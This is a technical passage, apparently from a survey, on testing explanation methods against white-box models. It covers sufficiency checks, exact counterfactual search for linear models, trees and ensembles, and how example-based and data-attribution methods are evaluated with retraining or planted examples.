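Sampling also works poorly for explanations that cover very few inputs. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider auditors who see only a random set of inputs with their outputs and explanations. The paper treats an explanation as a region plus a simple classifier that should match the model inside it. This definition covers LIME and gradient methods, but not SHAP. The number of inputs the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the data that falls in the smallest region.

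These regions can be tiny. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a simple dataset with *d* features on which a linear explanation of certain inputs must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1−*d*) of the data. With 20 features, that is less than one input in a billion. They conclude that auditors need more access to the model.

A tester with a white-box model has that access and can generate inputs inside the region instead of waiting for them to turn up. For simple models, the tester can often check the claim exactly. To test "income below 45" against the toy lender, a program only has to look for an applicant who meets that condition but is approved, and it finds one with an income of 42 and a debt of 5. For a decision tree, the program removes every branch that contradicts the explanation. If the remaining leaves all give the same output, the explanation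 is sufficient. For a linear model, the program sets each feature that the explanation leaves open to its least favourable value and checks whether the output changes.

How fast such a check can be depends on the model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves three results for models with yes-or-no features. The check takes time proportional to the model's size for a class of diagrams that includes decision trees, and the time is also manageable for perceptrons, which threshold a weighted sum. For neural networks with several layers, the problem is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

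Finding the best explanation can be harder than checking a given one. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), finding the shortest sufficient rule is NP-hard even for a decision tree, while finding the smallest set of features whose change would alter the output is easy for a tree but NP-hard for a neural network. A tester can therefore verify a rule without being able to compute the shortest one for comparison.

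An exact check fails an explanation if there is a single exception anywhere in the region. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) reports such checks on five datasets. On census data, 80.5% of the rules from Anchors and 61.3% of LIME's explanations failed, compared with 3.0% and 24.0% on lending data. A rule can fail this test and still be right almost always. Dasgupta and colleagues estimated a sufficiency of 0.98 for one anchor on the same census data. Some exceptions involve inputs that could never occur, such as a record of a married newborn. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) finds that background knowledge about the data rules out some of the exceptions that had invalidated explanations. The tester has to choose between failing an explanation for any exception, failing it only for a realistic one, and measuring the share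 of real cases that are exceptions.

That share depends on the data. Dasgupta and colleagues divided the census records into two populations with different proportions of high earners, without changing the model. Anchors had the highest estimated consistency in one population, at 0.93, and SHAP had the highest in the other, at 0.89. A tester who reports a sufficiency score for a white-box model should also report the input distribution used to compute it.

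White-box access to the model helps much less with checking consistency, because consistency depends on what the explainer returns for every other input. The impossibility proof still applies even if the tester knows the model completely. The tester can sometimes analyse the explainer itself, as with SHAP, but not when a language model writes the explanations.

An explainer may be less useful on complex models even if it stays accurate. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with no guarantee of closeness is informative for decision trees of limited depth, but not for trees of unlimited depth. An explainer could therefore pass the check on a small tree, where its counterfactuals support conclusions about other inputs. Its counterfactuals for a complex model could be just as accurate but support no such conclusions.

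### The same outputs for different reasons

Suppose an explainer gives a refused applicant the explanation "your income is below 40 and you live in the north". The toy lender refuses everyone who fits this description, so the explanation is perfectly sufficient, but the second condition is unnecessary because the lender does not use location. A program can detect unnecessary conditions by dropping each one in turn and checking whether the remaining conditions are still sufficient. *Eliminating The Impossible* reports that the vast majority of the correct explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchors contained more features than necessary.

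Dropping conditions does not help when the explanation describes a process that the model never used, such as a comparison with past cases. Nauta and colleagues argue more generally that fidelity, which measures how often an explanation predicts the same output as the model, "is *not* evaluating correctness", because nothing guarantees that the explanation follows the model's reasoning. They cite a proof by Anders and colleagues that for any classifier, someone can construct another with the same output on every data instance but arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps. The same objection applies to consistency and sufficiency, which also use only outputs.

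*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation also matches the model's internal steps. Looking inside a trained network does not always settle whether an explanation has explanatory faithfulness. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests two candidate algorithms against the internals of a small network trained to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It finds perfect implementations of both algorithms.

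Experiments on a network's internals can also miss errors. Causal scrubbing replaces internal values with ones that a proposed interpretation treats as equivalent, then checks whether the output stays the same. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses two interpretations that produce the same outputs through different internal steps, and causal scrubbing gives both a perfect score. A tester who wrote the white-box model by hand knows which steps it uses, but a score based only on outputs doesn't use that knowledge.

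The main reply is that many people want explanations in order to predict behaviour. Günther and colleagues give the example of a doctor who reads an attribution as a guide to what would happen if a patient's highlighted measurement changed. That is a claim about the model's output for a different input, and the doctor may not care how the model computes it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats success at such predictions as a measure of usefulness and as a special case of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) scores an explanation by how much it improves another model's predictions on related inputs. Established tests of attributions rest on a similar idea. Shanklin and colleagues show that each criterion they reconstruct tests whether the model's behaviour fits the claim the tester reads into the explanation.

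The reply is convincing for an applicant who wants to know what would reverse a refusal, but less convincing for a regulator who wants to know whether the lender used postcodes. If everyone with a low income lives in the north and everyone else lives in the south, "you live in the north" is as sufficient an explanation as "your income is below 40". A tester with a white-box model can tell the two apart by generating applicants whose income and postcode are unrelated, because the lender will then approve some northerners. Testing more inputs can't distinguish explanations that imply the same output for every input, such as claims that the lender tested debt before income or income before debt. To score those, the program has to compare the explanation with the model's known steps.

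## Counterfactual explanations: checking against an exact answer

Counterfactual explanations avoid this problem because they make no claim about the model's steps. "With an income of 40 and the same debt, you would have got the loan" is true of the toy lender whichever condition it tests first. Most people will also take it to mean that no smaller change would have been enough. A program can test the stated claim on any model, but testing the implied claim requires knowing the model's output for every smaller change.

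### Validity and minimality

A counterfactual is valid if the changed input produces the other output, which takes one query to check. A language model's earlier answer could influence its second one, so Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, put the changed input to the model in a new conversation.

A counterfactual is minimal if no valid one is closer to the original input. For the applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 6, four possible counterfactuals compare as follows, with distance measured as the sum of the changes:

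| Counterfactual | Toy lender's output | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debt 6 | Approved | 5 | Valid and minimal |
| Income 50, debt 6 | Approved | 15 | Valid but not minimal |
| Income 40, debt 4 | Approved | 7 | Valid, with an unnecessary change to debt |
| Income 35, debt 2 | Refused | 4 | Invalid |

The lender approves an income of 41, which is nearer to the applicant's than 50, so income 50 is not the closest approval. A program can find this out with one more query. It can also show that the change to debt in the third row is unnecessary by restoring the original debt and checking that the lender still approves. Queries alone cannot confirm the first row, because an untested smaller change might also work. To prove that a change is the smallest, the tester needs a model whose outputs can be worked out for whole ranges of inputs at once, or a set of inputs small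 enough to try in full.

The tester may also want to know whether a counterfactual changes the features that decided the case. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022) prove in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* that if a rule guarantees a refusal, every valid counterfactual must break that rule, so it must change at least one of the rule's features. "Income below 40" guarantees a refusal from the toy lender, so any valid counterfactual for this applicant changes income. Someone with an income of 35 and a debt of 12 also meets the rule "debt above 10", and needs to change both. A valid counterfactual therefore always includes the deciding features, and if it is also minimal, it leaves out irrelevant ones.

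### Computing the closest counterfactual

For a linear model, the answer is a formula. Suppose the model approves when its score *s*, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, is at least zero, and an applicant's score is negative. The score has to rise by |*s*|. If distance is the sum of the changes, the cheapest option is to change only the feature with the largest weight, ignoring signs, and the distance is

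|*s*| / max |*w*ᵢ|

If distance is measured in a straight line, the closest point changes every feature in proportion to its weight, and the distance is

|*s*| / √(Σ*w*ᵢ²)

The score 3*a* − 2*b* + 0*c* is −1 at the point (1, 2, 5). The closest counterfactual by the first measure raises *a* by 1/3. The closest by the second raises *a* by 3/13 and lowers *b* by 2/13, for a distance of about 0.28. Neither changes *c*, which has no effect on the score.

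For a decision tree, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, search the leaves one by one:

1. List the leaves that give the desired output, and write each leaf's conditions as a lower and an upper limit on every feature.
2. In each leaf, move a feature to the lower limit if its value is too low and to the upper limit if it is too high. Otherwise leave it alone.
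3. Calculate the distance to each of the resulting points and keep the closest.

A tree for the toy lender has one leaf that gives approval, which requires an income of at least 40 and a debt of at most 10. The search raises the income from 35 to 40 and leaves the debt at 6. On ordinary trees, including one that classified 784-pixel images, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's program took at most about 0.14 seconds per case.

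The closest counterfactual always lies on the edge of a leaf, which is a problem when the leaf excludes that edge. If the lender required an income of *more than* 40, then 40.1 would work, but 40.01 would be closer, and there would be no smallest change. Exact solvers avoid this by adding a small margin. The scoring program needs a matching tolerance, or it will mark correct answers wrong because of rounding.

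### How far explainers fall short

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada compared Feature Tweaking with exact answers and found that it was not optimal for single trees, although Tolomei and colleagues, who developed it, had said it was. On breast cancer data, all its counterfactuals were valid, but their average distance was 0.36, compared with an optimum of 0.13. On census income data, it found valid counterfactuals for only 28% of cases, and rounding its answers to real categories may have caused some of the failures.

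*Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) reports a larger comparison on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. The researchers built forests of 100 trees on five datasets and requested 1,000 counterfactuals from each explainer on each dataset. One explainer, DiCE, samples changed versions of the input and aims for variety. Another, LIRE, searches only regions that contain real data (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2023, *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*). A third, EECE, adds LIRE's candidates to those from an improved version of Feature Tweaking.

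| Explainer | Average distance as a multiple of the optimum | Cases without a valid counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Tweaking | 1.0 to 3.2 | 41% to 93% |
| DiCE | 1.0 to 4.8 | 1% to 17% |
| LIRE | 1.1 to 3.4 | 0% |
| EECE | 1.0 to 2.3 | 0% |

The ranges run from the best dataset to the worst. The distances leave out failed cases, which makes Feature Tweaking look better than it is. On credit data it matched the optimum whenever it found an answer, but it found none for 63% of the applicants. DiCE's distances are also weak evidence against it, because it looks for varied options and so will not always return the nearest. On data about reoffending, all four explainers averaged within about 10% of the optimum, so testing on that dataset alone would have shown little about how they differ.

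Mayne and colleagues obtained exact answers for models that nobody can read. They gave language models simple prediction tasks, such as judging from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000, and limited each task to between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs. They then collected the model's prediction for every input, which let them look up the closest counterfactual. They report three scores:

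- Validity is the share of counterfactuals that change the prediction.
- Excess distance is how much further a valid counterfactual goes than the closest one. A value of 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the dataset.
- Exact match is the share of all cases in which the model gives a closest counterfactual.

The study tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. When asked simply for a counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 gave a valid one every time, but its average excess distances on the three tasks were 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, its excess distances fell to 0.02 or less, but only about 40% of its counterfactuals were valid. No model achieved an exact match in more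 than 32% of cases on any task.

A test of validity alone would have given o3 full marks for the explanation that a mansion would cost more. Excess distance alone would be just as misleading, because it is measured only on valid counterfactuals. A model that always suggests a tiny change will succeed only when the input is already near the boundary, so its excess distance will be low however often it fails. Exact match avoids both problems, but it gives a slightly wrong answer the same score as a very wrong one.

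### Using counterfactuals to score other explanations

A counterfactual search can also check a rule by looking for exceptions. Geng and colleagues call a rule globally consistent if it has no exceptions. Global consistency corresponds to perfect sufficiency in Dasgupta and colleagues' framework.

One study tested rule explainers on 1,000 artificial classifiers. Each classifier was a rule with two, four, six or eight conditions, so the correct explanation was that rule. With two conditions, 61.7% of the rules from Anchors were consistent, as were 44.6% of those from MinSetCover, which looks for the shortest rule with no exceptions in a database. With six conditions, the figures fell to 7.8% and 1.3%. Two new explainers that used a counterfactual search to build and check their rules recovered the exact rule every time.

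The same classifiers would also work for scoring counterfactual explainers. Each one refuses an applicant only if every condition holds, so the closest approval breaks the condition that needs the smallest change. However, these classifiers are an easy test for rule explainers, because the model and the explanation use the same kind of condition. The new explainers did worse on neural networks, where between 1% and 23% of their rules were inconsistent. Geng and colleagues blame the counterfactual search, which sometimes missed exceptions. On a single tree, searching the leaves would remove that source of error.

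White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, used counterfactuals to score regression equations. Their explainer, CLEAR, fits an equation to the model's behaviour near an input, as LIME does. The equation implies how far each feature would have to move to flip the model's output. CLEAR compares this with the real distance, which it measures by changing that feature alone in regular steps until the output flips. In a diabetes example, the equation implied a fall of 0.512 in the scaled glucose reading and the measured fall was 0.557, an error of 0.045.

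White and d'Avila Garcez counted errors below 0.25 as successes. LIME's equations succeeded for 12% to 30% of the changes, depending on the dataset, and CLEAR's for 39% to 80%. Adding the measured flip points to CLEAR's regression data raised its range to between 55% and 99.8%, but that result is less impressive because the regression had already seen the points used in the test. Equations that fit the model well could still get the distances wrong. In one experiment they agreed with the model's classifications 98% of the time, but only 59% of the implied distances were close enough.

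CLEAR's measured distances are approximate. Regular steps can jump over a narrow range where the output changes, and a search that moves one feature at a time misses smaller joint changes. For the applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 12, a one-feature search would find no counterfactual.

### The choice of distance

Suppose the toy lender also approves anyone with an income of at least 38 and a debt of at most 4. The applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 6 now has two routes to approval, and which one is closer depends on which of three common distances is used.

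| Option | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debt 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Income 38, debt 4 | 5 | 3.6 | 2 |

The two options tie in the first column, so a program that compared an explainer's answer with a single stored counterfactual could reject a correct answer. It should compare distances instead. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada state that the sum of changes and the straight-line distance always lead to the same counterfactual on trees that test one feature at a time. That is true within a leaf, but these two options are in different leaves, and the second is closer only by straight-line distance.

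The total change also depends on each feature's units. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much its values typically vary. If this deviation is 10 for income and 2 for debt, the first option totals 0.5 and the second 1.3, which breaks the tie. They count any change of category as 1, but concede that a new degree is much harder to obtain than most other changes.

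Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 100 methods and knew of no user study that had established which distance matches people's sense of closeness. Researchers had tested only 21% of the methods on users. In experiments by Förster and colleagues, people rated counterfactuals with two or three changed features well above those with one, which counts against any score that rewards changing as few features as possible.

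The closest counterfactual may also be useless as advice. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada give the example of a 25-year-old whom a decision tree classified as earning less than $50,000. The closest counterfactual changed the person's race, native country and capital losses. When the researchers held race, sex and native country fixed, the search instead changed education, marital status and working hours. The second answer would be more useful to the 25-year-old, but an auditor would want to see the first because it revealed that race could affect the model's output. A fair test gives the exact search the same restrictions as the explainer, so that the explainer is not penalized for leaving race unchanged.

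Restrictions can also keep counterfactuals realistic. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026), an outlier detector accepted only 18% of the closest counterfactuals on a dataset of seeds and 22% on breast cancer data. Requiring plausibility raised both figures to 100%, but the search took longer.

Mothilal and colleagues argue that users need several different counterfactuals, because any single one may be impractical for them. More varied counterfactuals are usually less close to the original input, so the tester has to decide how to weigh variety against closeness. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, finds no clear guidelines for choosing measures beyond validity. Many of the measures conflict, and researchers often build an explainer to do well on particular measures, then report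 that it beats older methods on those same measures. Even very similar explainers can return quite different counterfactuals. Stefanowski's group therefore pools the output of several explainers and discards any counterfactual if another is better on some criteria and equal on the rest.

A tester with a decision tree can do something similar without choosing a distance. The leaf search finds the point in each approving leaf that changes each feature as little as the leaf allows. No other point in the leaf is closer under any distance that grows as a feature moves further from its original value, so the list of these points contains a best answer for every such distance. For the lender with two routes, both options in the table are on the list, and a program could accept either. Income 50 and debt 6 is not on the list, and it is no closer than income 40 and debt 6 under any such distance.

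### Exact answers for larger models

This approach works because a single tree has few leaves. In a forest, each region of inputs corresponds to a combination of leaves from different trees, and Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada say the computation needed for an exact search grows exponentially with the number of leaves. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collect proven results for different models in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. Finding the closest counterfactual is easy for single decision trees and perceptrons, but NP-hard for tree ensembles and for neural networks built from ReLU units, the standard simple kind. For nearest-neighbour classifiers with continuous features, it is easy if distance is measured in a straight line but NP-hard if it is measured as the sum of changes. With yes-or-no features, it is hard under both measures.

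Finding a near-optimal counterfactual is also hard in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no features, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponential factor of the best one, unless P = NP. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, sums of trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. It applies to a score that adds the output error to the weighted size of the change, not to distance alone. Much less is known about continuous features.

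Artelt and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for reasonable counterfactuals rather than optimal ones. That may suit a bank answering customers, but a tester can choose the model and compute the reference answers in advance, so the worst case matters less. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, showed that an integer-programming solver could find exact answers for ensembles of hundreds of trees within seconds. They also noted that approximate searches can give the same person different answers depending on where they start.

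Khouna, Emine and colleagues have since compared four exact solvers. Their own reduces each feature to a short list of intervals, because a tree ensemble treats all values between two neighbouring thresholds alike. With 100 trees of depth five, this solver and the one by Parmentier and Vidal both proved their answers optimal in more than 99% of cases within a 15-minute limit. On random forests whose trees vote with probabilities, the new solver's median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds, depending on the dataset, and from 9 to 43 seconds with the plausibility requirement.

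A tester doesn't need the exact answer if there is a proven minimum distance to any valid counterfactual. If an explainer's counterfactual is at a distance of 12 and no valid one can be closer than 10, it is at most 20% farther away than the closest valid one. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal obtain such minimums by mapping only part of a forest's regions and measuring the distance to the nearest unmapped part. On forests of up to 1,000 trees, a map of at most a million regions was enough to prove every answer optimal.

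### How much already runs without a person

For linear models and single trees, a program can do the entire check once the tester has fixed a distance, a tolerance and any restrictions. With solvers, this also works for fairly large tree ensembles. Dembinsky and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about automation for counterfactuals, which are already in the same format as the model's inputs. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's comparison with Feature Tweaking was nearly a white-box check, except that Feature Tweaking uses the tree's structure instead of treating the tree as opaque.

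For explainers meant to give the smallest change, the check tests validity and also detects exaggerated changes and irrelevant features. It does not test how the model reached its output, and Mayne and colleagues computed their exact answers without looking inside the language models. The white-box model is useful here mainly because it makes an exhaustive search possible.

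## Example-based explanations: checking against models that decide by known cases

An explanation that cites a past case, unlike a counterfactual, usually implies that the case influenced the decision. The toy lender doesn't use past cases, so it can't provide a correct answer to check such explanations against. The tester needs a model that uses past cases and a list of the ones it used.

### Models that come with a reference list

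Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, sort examples by their relation to the model. Similar examples are the training cases closest to the input. Influential instances are the training cases with the greatest effect on the trained model. Prototypes represent a whole class or dataset. Some simple classifiers supply a reference list for explanations of this sort:

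- A *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the *k* training cases closest to the input and takes a majority vote. The reference list is the cases that voted.
- A decision tree sends the input to a leaf, which has the majority label of the training cases that ended up there. The reference list is all the training cases in that leaf.
- A clustering classifier sorts the training cases into groups, labels each group by majority and puts the input in the group with the nearest centre. The reference list is the cases in that group.

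The list depends on the model as well as the data. Suppose a lender refused two past applicants, with incomes of 20 and 30, and approved three, with incomes of 38, 45 and 60. A new applicant has an income of 33. A decision tree that splits at 34, halfway between 30 and 38, refuses this applicant, and its list is 20 and 30. A vote among the three nearest neighbours approves the applicant, and its list is 30, 38 and 45. An explainer that used only the data would return the same list for both models, so it would be wrong about at least one of them.

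Nearest neighbours give the cleanest reference, because the classifier needs the past cases every time it decides. Su, Li and Lease (2023) point out in *Wrapper Boxes* that a trained decision tree would make the same predictions if its training data were deleted. The cases in a leaf explain how the leaf got its label, so the tree uses them in a weaker sense than a nearest-neighbour classifier does.

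### Wrapper boxes

Distances between raw pixels or word counts are often a poor guide to meaning, which would restrict the check to small tables of data. Su and colleagues get around this by putting a transparent classifier on top of a neural network:

1. They train a network for the task in the usual way.
2. They run every training text through it and store the numbers from its penultimate layer, the last internal representation before the output.
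3. They fit nearest neighbours, a decision tree or a clustering to these stored numbers.
4. For a new text, the network computes the representation and the transparent classifier decides.

They tested this "wrapper box" with three language models, BART, DeBERTa and Flan-T5. One task was to detect toxic statements, and the other was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The original networks were 81% to 83% accurate on the first and 90% to 92% on the second. Replacing their final step changed accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

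| Classifier on top | Toxic statements | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0 to +1.0 | −0.8 to +0.1 |
| Decision tree | −0.2 to +0.3 | −0.9 to +0.2 |
| Clustering | −1.0 to −0.2 | −2.8 to −0.1 |

Most of the differences were not statistically significant. But in the first task, a model can miss many toxic statements and still have fairly high accuracy, because three quarters of the statements are harmless. With DeBERTa, the decision tree caught only 62% of the toxic statements, while the original network caught 74%.

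The clusterings used only two or three groups, so an average reference list contains at least a third of the training data. An explainer could name many cases from such a list by chance. Nearest neighbours are therefore the better choice for a test.

A wrapper box's list explains the wrapper box, not the original network, which may decide differently. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (Yadav and Chaudhuri, 2021) measured how often a single nearest neighbour in a network's last layer had the label the network predicted. The labels matched for 99.8% of handwritten digits but only 88% of photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. Such disagreement matters little to a tester, who can treat the whole wrapper box as the model being explained. But the tester still doesn't know why the network placed two cases close together.

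A newer design builds the cases into the network itself. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, trained language models of up to 1.6 billion parameters that choose each next word with the help of a few active prototypes. The scores for all possible words are

*Wr* + Σ *a*ᵢ*Wp*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is a prototype, *a*ᵢ is how strongly the input activates it, *W* converts internal numbers into word scores, and *r* is whatever the prototypes leave out. On standard tests, these models did better than ordinary ones of the same size or came within 2.5 percentage points.

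A program can read each prototype's contribution directly from the formula, which gives an exact reference list of prototypes but not of training passages. Each prototype is a learned point near a group of passages, and the system looks up those passages only when someone wants to inspect the prototype. The remainder *r* can also contribute to the prediction.

### Consulted cases and influential cases

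"The examples responsible for this output" can mean the cases that the model consulted or the cases whose removal would have changed the output. The three-neighbour lender shows that these are not the same. For the applicant with an income of 33, removing each past case in turn gives these results:

| Case removed | Did it vote originally? | Neighbours after removal | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|
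| 20, refused | No | 30, 38, 45 | Approve |
| 30, refused | Yes | 38, 45, 20 | Approve |
| 38, approved | Yes | 30, 45, 20 | Refuse |
| 45, approved | Yes | 30, 38, 20 | Refuse |
| 60, approved | No | 30, 38, 45 | Approve |

The lender consulted 30, 38 and 45, but only 38 and 45 were influential. Removing 30, the closest case, does not change the approval, because 30 voted against it and its replacement, 20, votes the same way.

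With nearest neighbours, removing a single case that didn't vote never changes the decision. The effect is harder to predict with trees, because refitting a tree without one case can move its splits. In the tree described earlier, removing the case at 30 moves the split from 34 to 29, so the tree now approves the applicant. Removing the case at 20, which is in the same leaf, changes neither the split nor the decision.

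Both meanings are useful. An auditor may want to know which records a system consulted, while someone contesting a decision may want to know whether it would stand if some doubtful records were deleted. Su and colleagues searched for sets of training examples whose removal would reverse a decision. For nearest neighbours they always found one, with a median size of 211 examples for toxic statements and about 78 for sentence pairs. For clustering, the median on toxic statements was 6,377 of roughly 7,000 training examples. They removed examples only from the classifier on top and left the network's representation unchanged, so these figures don't include the examples' effect on the network itself.

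Ley and colleagues similarly distinguish what a particular trained language model does from what retraining without some of the data would do. The two can differ even when the explainer works well. Datamodels, an attribution method, estimates each example's effect by retraining a model on many subsets of the data. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, found that Datamodels did poorly on ambiguous inputs. They argue that the method explains a whole class of models, whose members disagree about those inputs.

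### Estimating influence without retraining

Removing every training example in turn and retraining a large network each time would take far too long. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, estimate the effect instead. The influence of training example *i* on a test input is

*g*ₜᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the model's error on the training example, meaning how that error changes with the model's parameters, *g*ₜ is the same for the test input, and *H* describes how sharply the total training error curves. A positive result means that the example helped.

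Suppose a model with one parameter learns the average of 2, 4 and 12, which is 6. Removing 12 lowers the average to 3, a change of −3. The influence function estimates this change by extrapolating linearly from the effect of a tiny reduction in the example's weight, and it predicts −2. This error would be negligible with thousands of examples. However, *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution (2025)* notes that the method assumes a convex error function and training that has fully converged, and deep learning often meets neither condition.

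Influence functions also need gradients, which a nearest-neighbour vote and a decision tree don't have. Logistic regression is a suitable white-box model for influence functions because a program can quickly refit it without any given example. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) reports such refits for 100 images of handwritten digits. Removing the example that influence functions ranked highest raised the error on the image by 0.0106 on average, while removing the nearest neighbour raised it by 0.0048. The standard errors were about 0.0024, so the gap is only suggestive.

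The two methods selected almost entirely different examples. In lists of up to 20, the most influential examples and the nearest neighbours overlapped by 1.3% to 2.7% for logistic regression and by 0.67% to 1.24% for a neural network trained on photographs. The lists could both be right, since logistic regression doesn't use neighbours to make predictions, and the nearest neighbour in raw pixels may have had little effect on training.

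Part of the difference comes from outliers. Across 10,000 test digits, influence functions ranked only 2,704 different training examples first, and the model had misclassified many of them. For the Russian surname "Vasyukov", the top examples were all Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese. Barshan and colleagues therefore divide an example's influence by its effect on the model as a whole. Their method, RelatIF, returned Russian names ending in "-kov", and its lists for the digits overlapped with the nearest neighbours by 26% to 35%. These examples are more plausible to a reader, but on the retraining test RelatIF's top example had slightly less effect than the outlier.

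Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, found only a modest rank correlation between similarity and gradient methods. They then removed each method's 500 top-ranked examples, retrained the model and measured how far the probability of its original prediction fell. On film reviews, it fell by 0.54 for the best similarity method and 0.53 for influence functions, compared with 0.02 for random examples. On sentence pairs, influence functions did better, with a fall of 0.41 against 0.31 for the best similarity method. Two lists can therefore differ a great deal and still have nearly the same effect when removed, so low overlap with one reference list doesn't prove that a list's examples lack influence.

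Another of their experiments tested whether explainers could find a suspected cause of errors. Some models wrongly conclude that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. For such errors, a good explainer should return training pairs that also share many words. The average word overlap in the returned pairs was 0.56 for two of the similarity methods, 0.55 for RelatIF's formula, and 0.43 for influence functions, which is barely above the 0.40 for random pairs.

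### Benchmarks that retrain or plant examples

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution (2025)* calls retraining the gold standard for judging these methods. The usual retraining test is the linear datamodeling score. The tester retrains the model on many random subsets of the data, often half of it each time. For each subset, the tester uses the attribution method to predict the retrained model's output on a test input, usually by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test inputs.

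The cost is enormous. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, used 300 subsets of CIFAR-10 with 40 training runs on each, or 12,000 networks. The repeats are necessary because two runs on the same subset give different outputs. If λ is the variance due to chance in training divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and *R* is the number of runs per subset, then the expected correlation is

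true correlation / √(1 + λ/*R*)

They estimated λ at 3.43 for CIFAR-10, so a method that predicted every subset's effect perfectly would score about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. Vary and colleagues show how to correct for this with as few as two runs. Their correction matches the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer training runs.

Chance may also explain an odd result from Yadav and Chaudhuri. When they retrained without a photograph's nearest neighbour, the predicted label changed for 21% of photographs, compared with 19% when they removed the 20 nearest. They suggest that the remaining data made up for the loss, but that would not explain why removing one example had as large an effect as removing 20. To separate the examples' effect from chance, a tester would also have to retrain with nothing removed.

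White-box models avoid both problems. A nearest-neighbour vote has no randomness and needs no training, so a program can compute the exact effect of removing each case.

Even a reliable positive score does not show that an explainer used what the model learned. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints (2025)* applied several attribution methods to networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing, and some of the methods still scored above zero on the linear datamodeling score. A tester should also run the explainer on an untrained network to see how much of the score remains.

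The alternative to retraining is to plant examples. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and tested whether attribution methods could find them. The methods did substantially worse when the harmless set included safe refusals of similar requests. No method was best on every task in the benchmark, and simple tools such as a language-model classifier sometimes did as well or better.

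In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used invented facts, which the model could have learned only from known documents. Some of these facts, for example, said that a made-up function always returns a certain value. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on *N* documents per fact, then counted how many of them were among the *N* documents an explainer ranked highest. With one document per fact, an attribution method called TRAK found about 90% of them. With 50, it found less than 10%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions brought the share it found close to zero.

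The reference is harder to interpret when facts are repeated. If 50 documents state a fact, removing one of them probably changes nothing, so a method that gives each a low score could be right about single removals. But Yu and colleagues showed that much of the failure came from the scoring. The standard training error has almost no gradient at words the model already predicts confidently, and averaging over a whole document dilutes the signal from the few words that state the fact. After they corrected for the model's confidence and averaged only the ten highest-scoring words, the recall of one simple gradient method rose from 1% to 100% in a test with 50 documents per fact. In a separate benchmark, they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. The confidence correction alone increased TRAK's effect on accuracy from 8% to 40%.

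BM25, a search formula that matches words without using the model, also did well on the planted facts. An explainer can therefore pass a planted-example test without being faithful, unless the tester removes shortcuts such as word overlap. Jiao and colleagues paraphrased their factual examples for this reason.

### What an example leaves unsaid

A correct list can still mislead. Suppose the three-neighbour lender compares only incomes, but the approved applicants with incomes of 38 and 45 happen to live in the north, like the new applicant. Someone who reads their files might conclude that the lender favours applicants from there. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the colour matters when the model compares only shape.

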